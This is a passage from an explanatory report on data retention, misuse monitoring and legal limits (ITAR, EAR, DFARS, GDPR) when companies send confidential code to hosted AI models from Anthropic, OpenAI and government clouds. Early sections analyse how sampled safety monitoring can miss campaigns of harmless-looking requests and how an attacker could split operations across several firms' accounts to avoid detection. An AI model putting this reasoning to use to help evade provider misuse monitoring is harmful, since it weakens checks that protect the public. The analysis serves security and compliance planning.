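With PSP, most exchanges leave no safety record. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, the system records an exchange only if a classifier refers it for further checks or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days. The bank may not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. If the bank turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's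 key alone can't decrypt the record.

OpenAI's software then looks for patterns across related records. If it finds one, the bank gets the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see its category and severity. The staff can then decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, may choose to show OpenAI the text.

Sampling reduces the amount of code stored, but it makes it harder to find campaigns made up of harmless-looking requests, which a classifier won't refer. At a hypothetical sampling rate of 1%, a campaign of 500 such requests would leave about five records. A campaign of 20 would have less than a 2% chance of leaving two or more, the minimum needed to see any pattern. A higher rate would catch more campaigns but also store more of the customer's code.

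EFS appears to store more. Pogorelec describes organisations keeping their inputs and outputs in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the required period as 30 days. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. The two reports would be consistent if, as with PSP, customers may keep records for longer than 30 days but not delete them sooner.

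When Anthropic's software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the Safety Case from storage or feeds it into its existing system for security alerts. The bank sets the access rules and encrypts the data with its own keys. According to Pogorelec, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models.

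| | Anthropic's default, bought directly | EFS | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the records | Anthropic's storage | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Contents | All prompts and answers | Prompts and answers in a rolling window | Referred exchanges and a sample |
| Encryption keys | Anthropic's, with customer keys as an option for eligible firms | Customer's | Customer's key needed as well, if turned on |
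| Who reviews a flagged exchange | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers pay their cloud company for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. PSP customers presumably do too, since the records are in their own accounts. The storage itself should be cheap. A billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, come to roughly 4 gigabytes of plain English text at about four characters each. Staff time probably costs more, because someone has to manage the keys and investigate the alerts.

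Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is honest. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its account or one of its own agents has broken into a database. But a criminal who opens a company account would receive the alerts about his own attack. OpenAI gets at least a category and a severity. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement whether it receives a copy of the flag, though its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers on temporary ZDR. Both companies therefore have a reason to check who a customer is before offering these terms.

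Separate storage may also make it harder to spot a campaign that spans several companies. An attacker with stolen credentials from five firms can split one operation across those firms' accounts. Under the June rule, Anthropic could compare the records of all its direct customers in one place. With EFS, the five firms' records are in five cloud accounts under five keys. Anthropic's software can read each set, but the announcement doesn't explain whether the software may combine what it finds.

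Either system is a clear improvement on the June rule for a security team, because the team's own colleagues review the flags that its scans set off. But the team also has to protect a new store of sensitive text. If the bank scans its code every week, the records will at any time include several weeks of confirmed flaws, some of them not yet fixed.

### Does data sent through Bedrock leave AWS?

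Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic have given conflicting accounts of what happens to data that customers send to covered models through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic says the data stays with Amazon. In June it wrote that retained data "stays in your AWS environment", and it later shortened this to "stays in AWS" and referred readers to Amazon's documentation. The later wording is a weaker assurance, because customers control the storage in their own AWS environment, while "in AWS" could mean storage that belongs to Amazon.

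Some of the confusion probably comes from two products with similar names. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, sold through Amazon. Anthropic handles retained data there as it does for direct customers, so anyone using that product gives text to Anthropic. Amazon runs the other product, Bedrock.

The November release largely settles the matter for customers who use EFS through Bedrock, because Amazon operates the safeguards itself and, Pogorelec reports, the entire data flow stays within Amazon's environment. The same is true of deployments that Google manages. For Bedrock customers who remain on the default 30-day retention, Amazon's terms are a more reliable source than Anthropic's description, since their contract is with Amazon. A firm whose rules allow its code on AWS but nowhere else should therefore choose Bedrock with EFS, or get Amazon's answer in writing before it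 turns retention on.

### What the provider still reads

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This claim is too strong, because plain ZDR leaves no record for anyone to search, while EFS needs one that Anthropic's software can open and read. The DeepLearning.AI article objects more broadly that a promise about what employees can see doesn't cover what the company's systems can see. When that article appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

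EFS and PSP deal only with what remains after the model has answered. While the model is working on the payment module, the code is readable on the provider's server, where an intruder or a dishonest employee with enough access could copy it. Confidential computing aims to close this gap. EFS and PSP also don't help a firm whose supplier has forbidden it to show code to third parties.

Even plain ZDR has exceptions that a security team could easily miss. OpenAI offers it only to approved customers and only for some functions. The batch service, which suits an overnight scan of a large codebase, is not eligible. Neither is uploaded file storage or the hosted agents service, which keeps its data until the customer deletes it. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may keep an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, that tool's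 operator follows its own retention policy. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic's ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) is similarly narrow. It requires Anthropic's approval and covers the API and products that use a company's API key, including Claude Code. It doesn't cover beta products or Claude for Work unless the contract includes them. A developer who switches from Claude Code to the chat window to ask about the same function may therefore lose ZDR coverage without noticing.

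OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for a model from specific customers after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical paper on PSP for the details. Safety Retention applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and it lets OpenAI's staff read content that its classifiers have flagged.

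OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are closer than they looked in August, when OpenAI seemed to have kept its promise and Anthropic to have broken one. Both companies can end ZDR for a customer. OpenAI gives approved customers ZDR by default and reserves exceptions, while Anthropic retains data by default for covered models and grants exceptions. Security teams have more reason than most customers to expect a Safety Retention notice, because hunting for flaws can look like severe risk activity. A team whose client contracts depend on ZDR should decide in advance which model it would use if it received one.

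### What smaller firms can get

Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what a bank would need. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them". Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so such praise is weak evidence that EFS works well, though the list of customers suggests whose needs it was built around.

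The result suits a large bank, which already has a cloud account with managed keys, an audit team, and people who investigate alerts all day. A software company with ten employees may have the cloud account but nobody to read a Safety Case, and it can't count on being accepted. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing it does not guarantee access, and even in the public beta only eligible organisations get setup instructions. PYMNTS reports that the June policy continues for non-enterprise subscribers.

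Any commercial customer can still use Fable 5.2 if it accepts 30-day retention. That may be reasonable for a small firm with an ordinary product, since its code is often already stored with a cloud host. A firm that can't accept retention can apply for zero data retention on an older Anthropic model or a new OpenAI one, but either company must approve the request.

A small firm may also get better terms through another company's product. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR on the Fable models to their eligible business customers. Factory and Cognition, which sell coding agents, are among the companies that endorsed EFS as a way to bring Claude's strongest models to customers with sensitive code. A small firm that uses such a product avoids negotiating with Anthropic, but one more company handles its code.

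So far, the largest regulated firms have gained most from the change, partly because they have more bargaining power. A system that sends alerts to the customer also depends on the customer being trustworthy, which is easier to establish for Wells Fargo than for an unknown start-up. But small suppliers write much of the software that large banks run, and a flaw that a supplier couldn't scan for ends up in the bank's systems anyway.

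### The Justice Department asks about ZDR

US prosecutors may now ask companies why an AI provider isn't storing their data, whereas until December 2026 companies mostly had to justify such storage to clients and regulators. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". The memo directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its people and its AI systems did. Robinson (2026) reports that the memo mentions ZDR by name: prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable, considering how risky the company's use of AI was, and whether the company kept other evidence.

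The memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular way of keeping records. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department says it won't act as a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance therefore matters mainly when prosecutors assess how well a company already under investigation controlled its systems, and by then it is too late for the company to start keeping records.

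ZDR and the memo conflict less than they seem to, because ZDR limits only what the provider stores. The customer can still keep its own log of every instruction and action. The reasonableness test also depends on how the model is used. A model that only reads code and lists possible flaws can do little harm, so a brief record may be enough. An agent that tests attacks on live systems could break into someone else's server, and the company would then need to show what it had told the agent to do.

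EFS and PSP provide only part of such a record. An investigation may begin long after the 30-day period, and PSP keeps only the exchanges it refers or samples. The memo's questions include whether staff independent of the work could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. A company relying on either system would at least have to stop automatic deletion in time.

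A security team can keep a fuller record without copying its confidential code again. Its code repository already stores every past version, so the log needs only the version number, the names of the files the agent read, the agent's instructions and the commands it ran. The findings are harder to leave out, and the team would have to guard them as closely as the code. Robinson considers it unsettled how prosecutors will treat a company that chose ZDR to comply with a privacy law.

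## Defence and other regulated data: when sending code to a cloud model breaks the law

A defence supplier that sends the wrong file to a hosted model may violate US export law, even if nobody misuses the file. For example, a hypothetical American firm with 40 employees makes a signal-processing board for a military radar. The firm writes the board's firmware (the software built into the device) and wants a hosted model to check it for flaws.

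The law doesn't completely forbid sending defence code to a cloud model, but it sets conditions that an ordinary AI service may be unable to promise to meet. Encryption exemptions offer very little relief from those conditions. Rules on health, banking and personal data are easier to satisfy because they usually let a firm use an outside provider under a suitable contract.

### Which rules cover the firmware

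The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. A firm checks the munitions list first, because an item on it falls outside the EAR.

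Category XI of that list covers military electronics, including many radars. In its encryption guidance, BIS gives Category XI as an example of software and technical data that another agency controls. According to the National Law Review, "technical data" under ITAR means the information and software required at every stage of a defence article's life, from design to maintenance. Firmware that detects targets in radar echoes almost certainly qualifies. The ITAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces generally treats foreign defence articles like American ones, so a driver that the firm licensed from a Norwegian supplier for this radar could be controlled too.

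Other software on the board may fall under different rules. Firmware for a power supply designed for the radar would probably come under the EAR, and a general-purpose operating system that anyone can download usually needs no licence. Suppose public code makes up 60% of the firmware and the flaws are spread evenly. With the detection rates from the earlier example of 100 flaws (60% for the hosted model and 35% for a self-hosted one), scanning the other 40% of the code with the self-hosted model misses 10 more flaws than scanning everything with the hosted model. Leaving that 40% unscanned misses 24 more. The real numbers are probably higher, because many people have already searched the public code, while nobody outside the firm may ever have reviewed its signal processing.

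A firm that classifies its code wrongly can break the law without knowing it. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists misclassification and unlicensed exports of technical data among the frequent sources of trouble with regulators. A firm that is unsure can ask the State Department to rule on which regulations apply, but it should treat the code as ITAR-controlled while it waits.

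### Sending the code to a server in the United States

Uploading controlled code to another company's server is not necessarily an export. Under the ITAR, any transfer of technical data from a person in the United States to a "U.S. person" there is not an export (eCFR, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, 22 CFR 120.54). The EAR has a nearly identical exception (BIS, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, 15 CFR 734.18).

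US persons include citizens, permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify, so the radar firm may send either of them its firmware without a licence, as long as the firmware stays on US servers and no foreign person sees it.

The firm can usually use a contract to fix where its code is processed. Some hosted services move requests between regions when their servers are busy, and a request processed in Dublin has left the country. The firm needs a guarantee of US processing that also covers logs, backups and any outside tools the model calls.

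### Foreign staff at the provider

It is much harder for the firm to know who can read the code. If a foreign engineer at the provider's San Francisco office opens the firmware, the law treats this as a deemed export to the engineer's country. The State Department explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that a release occurs when a foreign person gains access to the data, and that whoever provided the access is the exporter. A foreign employee who could have opened the file but never did has therefore not received it. But the firm has no way to check whether a foreign employee opened the file, and the State Department can impose civil penalties of more than $1 million per violation without proving intent.

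The EAR determines a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, whereas the ITAR also counts citizenships they used to hold. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is a Canadian under the EAR, but showing that engineer ITAR data is an export to China as well as Canada, and the State Department would almost certainly refuse permission for the export to China.

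A provider's server engineers, support staff and misuse reviewers may all be able to read a customer's text. Security work adds to the risk because a search for flaws resembles an attack and is more likely to reach a human reviewer. Under Anthropic's default 30-day retention, that reviewer is one of Anthropic's own approved staff. Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves much less to review later, though an engineer with enough access to the server could still read code while the model processes it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer systems send flagged exchanges to the customer's own staff. Banks asked for this for other reasons, but it also suits a radar supplier, which can assign the reviews to US citizens.

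Leading AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and the US government has shown that it regards them as possible recipients of controlled items. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government's June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models covered foreign persons on Anthropic's own staff. In principle, a defence supplier could seek a licence for particular foreign employees at its AI provider. But a provider whose rota changes every week is unlikely to cooperate, so in practice the supplier needs a service that only US persons operate.

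Under the EAR, showing a foreign person source code inside the United States can be a deemed export, but showing them the compiled program is not. The ITAR make no such distinction. If the firm's power-supply firmware falls under the EAR, the firm could let a hosted model examine the compiled version on US servers with little concern about who works for the provider. The model would lack the names and comments that make a program easier to analyse. It might also reconstruct something close to source code in its answer, and showing that to foreign staff could again be a deemed export.

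### What the encryption exemptions allow

Both sets of regulations exempt encrypted data, on these conditions:

| | ITAR, 22 CFR 120.54 | EAR, 15 CFR 734.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Unclassified technical data | Unclassified technology or software |
| Encryption | End to end, using modules that meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or other means at least as strong as AES-128 | End to end, using modules that meet FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or equally effective means |
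| Keys | No third party receives the means of decryption | Same |
| Recipient | The sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorisation | No separate limit |
| Countries | Not intentionally sent to a person in, or stored in, a proscribed country such as China, and not sent from one | Not intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo |

Data that only passes through a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there. Giving someone access to data only in encrypted form doesn't count as an export, so foreign administrators may manage the disks that store it.

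The State Department created its exemption for data that passes through or is stored on foreign communications infrastructure, as the Federal Register (2019) notice explains. Under the exemption, if the radar firm encrypts its firmware, backs it up on a German server and keeps the only key, the backup is not an export.

A hosted model has to decrypt the code before it can look for flaws. If a third party runs the model, that party holds the means of decryption, so the encryption exemption fails unless the provider counts as the intended recipient. Under the ITAR, that recipient must be a US person in the United States or have authorisation. A US provider with US servers could already receive the code unencrypted under the ordinary rule for domestic transfers. For that provider, the exemption adds protection only while the code is in transit, for instance if the traffic passes through Canada,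 and doesn't cover anything the provider does with the readable copy.

The exemption in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) has no such limit on recipients, but it covers only the delivery of encrypted code to a foreign AI company. Once people at the company read the controlled code, that counts as a release and may need a licence. Under the EAR, a firm that knowingly hands over "access information" for controlled code, such as a key or password, also needs the same permission as it would to hand over the code.

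The condition on keys also affects the records that providers keep for misuse monitoring. Even if the customer encrypts these records with its own keys, the provider's software must be able to decrypt them, so a supplier that kept them in a foreign data centre would struggle to argue that no third party holds the means of decryption. The supplier should keep them in the United States, where it doesn't need the exemption.

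A supplier has the best chance of qualifying for the exemption if it uses confidential computing. It would encrypt the firmware so that only one protected area of a processor could decrypt it. If that area counts as the supplier's own, the sender and the recipient are the same person, which both regulations allow, and nobody else has the key. But the provider's software runs inside the area and reads the code, and the provider owns the machine. Neither regulation settles whether the exemption would apply. Researchers have also developed methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted, which would fit the exemption's wording better, but these are so far too slow for large language models. For a supplier using US servers, the main benefit of confidential computing is practical, because it prevents foreign administrators from reading the code.

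### Official guidance on AI services

Neither exemption mentions AI. The nearest official guidance appears to be two advisory opinions that BIS issued in 2009 and 2011 on ordinary cloud computing. BIS reasoned that a company that only supplies computing capacity is not the exporter of its customers' data, so most of the responsibility falls on the user. A model provider does more than supply computing capacity, because its model interprets the code and writes an answer, and its staff may review both. It is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to model providers. Even if it does, it protects the provider and not the radar firm.

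The model's output is also a legal problem, because a list of flaws in radar firmware, with corrected code, is probably technical data in its own right. A Just Security article argues that today's models can likely generate controlled information, and that the State and Commerce Departments "have yet to address this challenge with authoritative guidance". The article concerns what models produce rather than what users send them, but a security scan involves both. If the provider trained a later model on the radar code, that model might repeat parts of it to users abroad, so the contract should rule out training as well.

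General guidance would give the firm limited protection, because BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* carries a notice that the information on the page creates no enforceable rights. A supplier that wants more certainty can request an advisory opinion on its planned arrangement, though a firm with 40 employees may prefer to keep the code on its own machines.

### The Pentagon's rules for contractors

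Passing the export tests is not enough if the firmware is also *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which is government information that isn't classified but that the holder can't make public. Technical data that a supplier produces under a military contract often qualifies. Code that the firm developed with its own money and never delivered to the government may not qualify, even if the ITAR cover it. In practice the distinction is unclear, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors complain of inconsistent CUI marking.

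The main contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect CUI under NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard. A contractor may use an outside cloud to store, process or transmit it only if the cloud meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The provider must also support incident reports and preserve evidence. Echelon Cyber, a security firm, notes that contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours and that large contractors can pass the clause down to their suppliers.

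The clause applies to most AI services because it covers processing. A provider with ZDR stores little, but it still processes the code, so a promise to delete doesn't satisfy the clause. FedRAMP Moderate approval doesn't satisfy the export rules, because it doesn't require the cloud's staff to be US persons. The radar firm therefore has to check a service against both the clause and the export rules.

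| Where the firm sends its firmware | Export rules | DFARS cloud rule, if the firmware is CUI |
|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot | High risk, since location and readers are unknown | Fails |
| An ordinary business account with ZDR and US servers | Depends on whether foreign staff see the text | Fails without FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent |
| A FedRAMP Moderate cloud with staff of mixed nationality | Same | Passes, if the approval covers the AI service itself |
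| A FedRAMP Moderate cloud that only US persons operate | Passes | Same |
| A self-hosted model on the firm's own network | Passes, if the firm keeps its own foreign staff out | No outside cloud, but NIST SP 800-171 still applies |

The government enforces the cloud rule. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle Justice Department claims about its cybersecurity. One claim was that an outside company had hosted MORSECORP's email without meeting the FedRAMP Moderate requirements. A model provider that reads CUI is in much the same position as that email host.

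### What the certification pause changes

The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors follow these rules. *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, from the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, explains that CMMC applies to any contractor or subcontractor that handles CUI or a less sensitive category called federal contract information. Level 1 covers federal contract information, Level 2 covers CUI, and Level 3 is for high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers. The radar firm would normally need Level 2.

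Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, lets contractors assess themselves. Phase 2 would have required many contractors that handle CUI to pass an outside assessment from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reports that officials must remove requirements for outside assessments from current tenders and contracts during the suspension. Self-assessments, the DFARS clause and its cloud requirements remain in force.

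Cost was the main reason for the pause. Some smaller suppliers had told Reuters that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimates that compliance can cost a small firm up to $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself. It also says that Phase 2 would have required more than 120,000 small businesses to seek compliance (SBA, 2026).

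The Pentagon's estimate for an outside assessment is far lower, at about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 goes to the assessor. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, explains most of the gap. The Pentagon assumed that contractors already had the security controls their contracts have required since 2017, so it left out the cost of installing them. On the SBA's figures, a firm that replaces the outside assessment with a self-assessment saves about $205,000 but still faces nearly two thirds of the cost.

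There were also too few assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Singh (2026), in a consultancy's guide for chief executives, estimates that about 76,000 of the 220,000 companies affected by CMMC need outside Level 2 certification. If each certificate lasts three years, each assessment organisation would have to complete an average of about 275 assessments a year. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acknowledged when announcing the pause that there were not enough assessors for the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

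By September, the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had since outlined short- and medium-term changes. Around the start of November, Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* still described Phase 2 as suspended.

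The pause changes what a supplier must prove, but the limits on what it may send to an AI model still apply. An outside assessor might have noticed engineers pasting CUI into a chatbot, while a firm that assesses itself may not look. There is reason to doubt such self-assessments. CSIS cites a 2022 review by the Pentagon's inspector general that found all ten research contractors it examined in breach of the security standards. The Pentagon will still do some checks itself, and a contractor that wrongly certifies its compliance risks a fraud claim.

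The costs fall hardest on small firms, which could also gain the most from an AI scan, since a company with 40 employees is unlikely to have a team of security researchers. If it has already built a compliant network for its CUI, adding a self-hosted model there is a fairly small step. If it hasn't, it has a more serious compliance problem than how to run an AI scan.

### Health records and bank supervision

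Outside defence, the law more often sets conditions on sharing data than forbids it. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may let an outside company process patient records if the company signs a *business associate agreement*. This contract limits how the company uses the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches. The hospital must also normally share only the minimum necessary for the task.

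HIPAA treats encryption almost the opposite way from the export rules. The Department of Health and Human Services said in 2016 that a cloud company storing encrypted patient records is a business associate even if it has no key. The hospital therefore still needs a contract with the company, but under that contract the company may decrypt and read the records. A hosted model can readily process them under the same kind of contract.

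US bank regulators take a similar approach. In their 2023 joint guidance on outside suppliers, they expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, write suitable terms into the contract and monitor the supplier afterwards, with more care where the service is critical. The guidance doesn't ban any type of supplier, including AI providers. Regulators are stricter about their own examination reports, which remain confidential government property even in the bank's hands. A security team that adds an examiner's findings to a prompt, to direct the model to particular weaknesses, could break the confidentiality rules even though the bank may send its code to the same model.

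### Personal data in the EU

Most source code contains no personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't restrict sending it to a model. But a firm can easily miss the exceptions. Programmers sometimes copy real customer records into test files, and a repository's history lists the name and email address of everyone who changed the code. To avoid sending this data, a firm can usually leave out the history and replace the customer records with invented ones.

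Logs and crash dumps (the memory copies in crash reports) are much more likely than code to contain personal data. This includes user names, as well as internet addresses if the firm can link them to people. The defender can't always remove this data before sending the files, because an account name may be what connects one event in an intrusion to the next. Replacing each name with a consistent label preserves those connections. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data treated this way is not always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people, but the firm that holds the key must still treat it as personal.

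If personal data remains, the GDPR requires the firm to have a legal basis for processing it. The regulation's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The provider must also sign a contract to act only on the firm's instructions. If the data leaves the EU, the firm needs a legal safeguard for the transfer, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses. A promise of zero data retention makes these conditions easier to meet, but all of them still apply.

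EU banks and insurers have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, and their contracts must state where the supplier processes data. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for audits and a way to leave. These firms must also test their own systems, and DORA lists source code reviews, where feasible, among the suitable tests. Hosted models are good at such reviews, but a firm that buys one must follow DORA's rules on suppliers.

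These conditions take time to meet, which matters most during an attack. DORA requires a first report within four hours after a firm classifies an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident. The GDPR allows 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities. A bank is unlikely to negotiate a data-processing contract with an AI company in that time. A firm that wants a hosted model to read its logs during an incident therefore has to sign the contract beforehand, and the terms should cover crash dumps and logs as well as code.

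## Frontier models installed in government clouds and closed facilities

AWS GovCloud (US) is a pair of Amazon cloud regions that US citizens operate on US soil. The hypothetical radar firm with 40 employees can send its firmware to a model there without checking the nationality of every engineer at the model's maker. A customer can also run Google's Gemini on a server in its own building, without an outside connection if necessary. Confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory, can reduce how much the customer has to trust whoever runs the machine.

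By late 2026, several of these services offered models within weeks of their public release. They took much longer to offer a model that would search for security flaws when asked, and many small firms still can't easily get one.

### A request inside GovCloud

Suppose the radar firm asks a Claude model in GovCloud to check its firmware. The firm's software encrypts the code and sends it to Amazon's Bedrock service. The model's weights (its trained parameters) are already on Amazon's servers in the region, so the code doesn't have to go to Anthropic. The server decrypts the code, runs the model and returns the answer. AWS says that no operator, including its own staff and the model's maker, can access prompts, answers or weights "during inference" (while the model is running).

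That promise doesn't cover records that Amazon keeps afterwards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is a covered model, and AWS says in its release post that customers who use it must accept up to 30 days of retention and human review by Amazon personnel. The records stay within AWS, and Amazon doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. In its GovCloud announcement, AWS (2026) notes that the extra rules for covered models apply wherever Amazon offers those models. AWS doesn't specify in either text whether reviewers of GovCloud records must be US citizens. The radar firm should get a written answer, because showing its code to a foreign reviewer would be an export. Eligible customers can choose zero data retention instead, but only until 31 December 2026, when customer-held logs are due to replace it.

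A little information can also leave the region. AWS warns customers not to put export-controlled data in the settings of a model evaluation job, including tags and the names of storage folders. Some other metadata may leave GovCloud if the customer asks Amazon to investigate a problem. A firm that names a folder after an unannounced radar mode could therefore reveal that the mode exists, even though its code stays in the region.

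AWS says GovCloud supports work under the ITAR export rules. Its Bedrock service also has FedRAMP High approval, which is stricter than the Moderate level that defence contracts require, and approval at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified information. But the government approvals apply to individual models, so a contractor that needs them may have to wait after a model becomes available. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the approvals for OpenAI's GPT models on 25 June, three weeks after GPT-5.4 became available in GovCloud. AWS's list of approvals, *Amazon Bedrock models*, included no Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation in a May 2026 version, although Amazon had sold Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers since February.

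Other clouds have similar approvals. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) lists FedRAMP High approval for Claude on Google's Vertex AI service and for Claude for Government, Anthropic's own product for agencies. In October, Anthropic was still seeking FedRAMP Moderate approval for Claude Enterprise, its ordinary business product.

### How far the government versions trail

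The table compares public release dates with release dates in government clouds. The public dates for the Claude models come from Amazon, except the date for Mythos 5.2, which comes from Anthropic's announcement of 9 November. The public dates for the two GPT models come from OpenAI's version names.

| Model | Public version | Government cloud | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026, Azure Secret and Top Secret | 35 days |
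| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3 June, GovCloud | 90 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Second half of June, GovCloud | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | By 23 July, GovCloud | About 3 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September, GovCloud | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, for approved users | 30 November, GovCloud | 21 days |

The government dates come from Microsoft's January 2026 announcement, AWSInsider's *AWS Release Radar* (2026), Anthropic, and AWS's notices for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the long wait for GPT-5.4 looks like the exception.

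Government clouds don't always get every model in a new family at once. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models for GovCloud on 24 August, but not the strongest, Sol. Federal agencies could get Sol that month through ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). Microsoft added all three to its government cloud on 9 September, as it announced in *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

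Classified clouds seem to receive fewer updates. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds quickly, but *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024) still listed it for them in an August 2026 update. By then, agencies doing unclassified work had GPT-5.6. Sanfilippo also warns that the arrival of new services in Azure Government "isn't entirely predictable or assured".

### Models that will search for flaws

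For a security team, the delay is longer than the gap between versions suggests. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models, including Fable 5.1, have safeguards that "block most cyber work". From 1 September, the radar firm could give Fable 5.1 access to its firmware in GovCloud, but the model would probably have refused much of the work involved in a serious search for flaws.

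Anthropic relaxes these safeguards for security teams that pass its verification programme. The expanded programme opened on 6 October and reached GovCloud on 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Approved teams can use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 there. GovCloud is the first region where they can use Mythos on data subject to the ITAR. Selected companies had been scanning their code with Mythos Preview since April, so defenders with export-controlled code waited more than seven months longer for a model of this class.

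Refusals can cancel out the advantage of a better model. In the earlier invented example, the hosted model found 60% of the flaws in the code it read, and the self-hosted model found 35%. If the hosted model refused to examine more than about 42% of the code, it would find fewer flaws than the self-hosted one. A firm without approval for the relaxed safeguards may therefore be better off with the weaker model.

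The evidence that Mythos helps with government work is promising, but it consists of selected successes. One analyst at Booz Allen, a large government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems across 138 code repositories in 12 days. Booz Allen said the work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic also describes a federal team that used Mythos to find a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical system. The team found and patched it in about two days, and a human test the month before had missed it. Anthropic doesn't report how many similar scans found nothing useful.

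### Gemini in the customer's building

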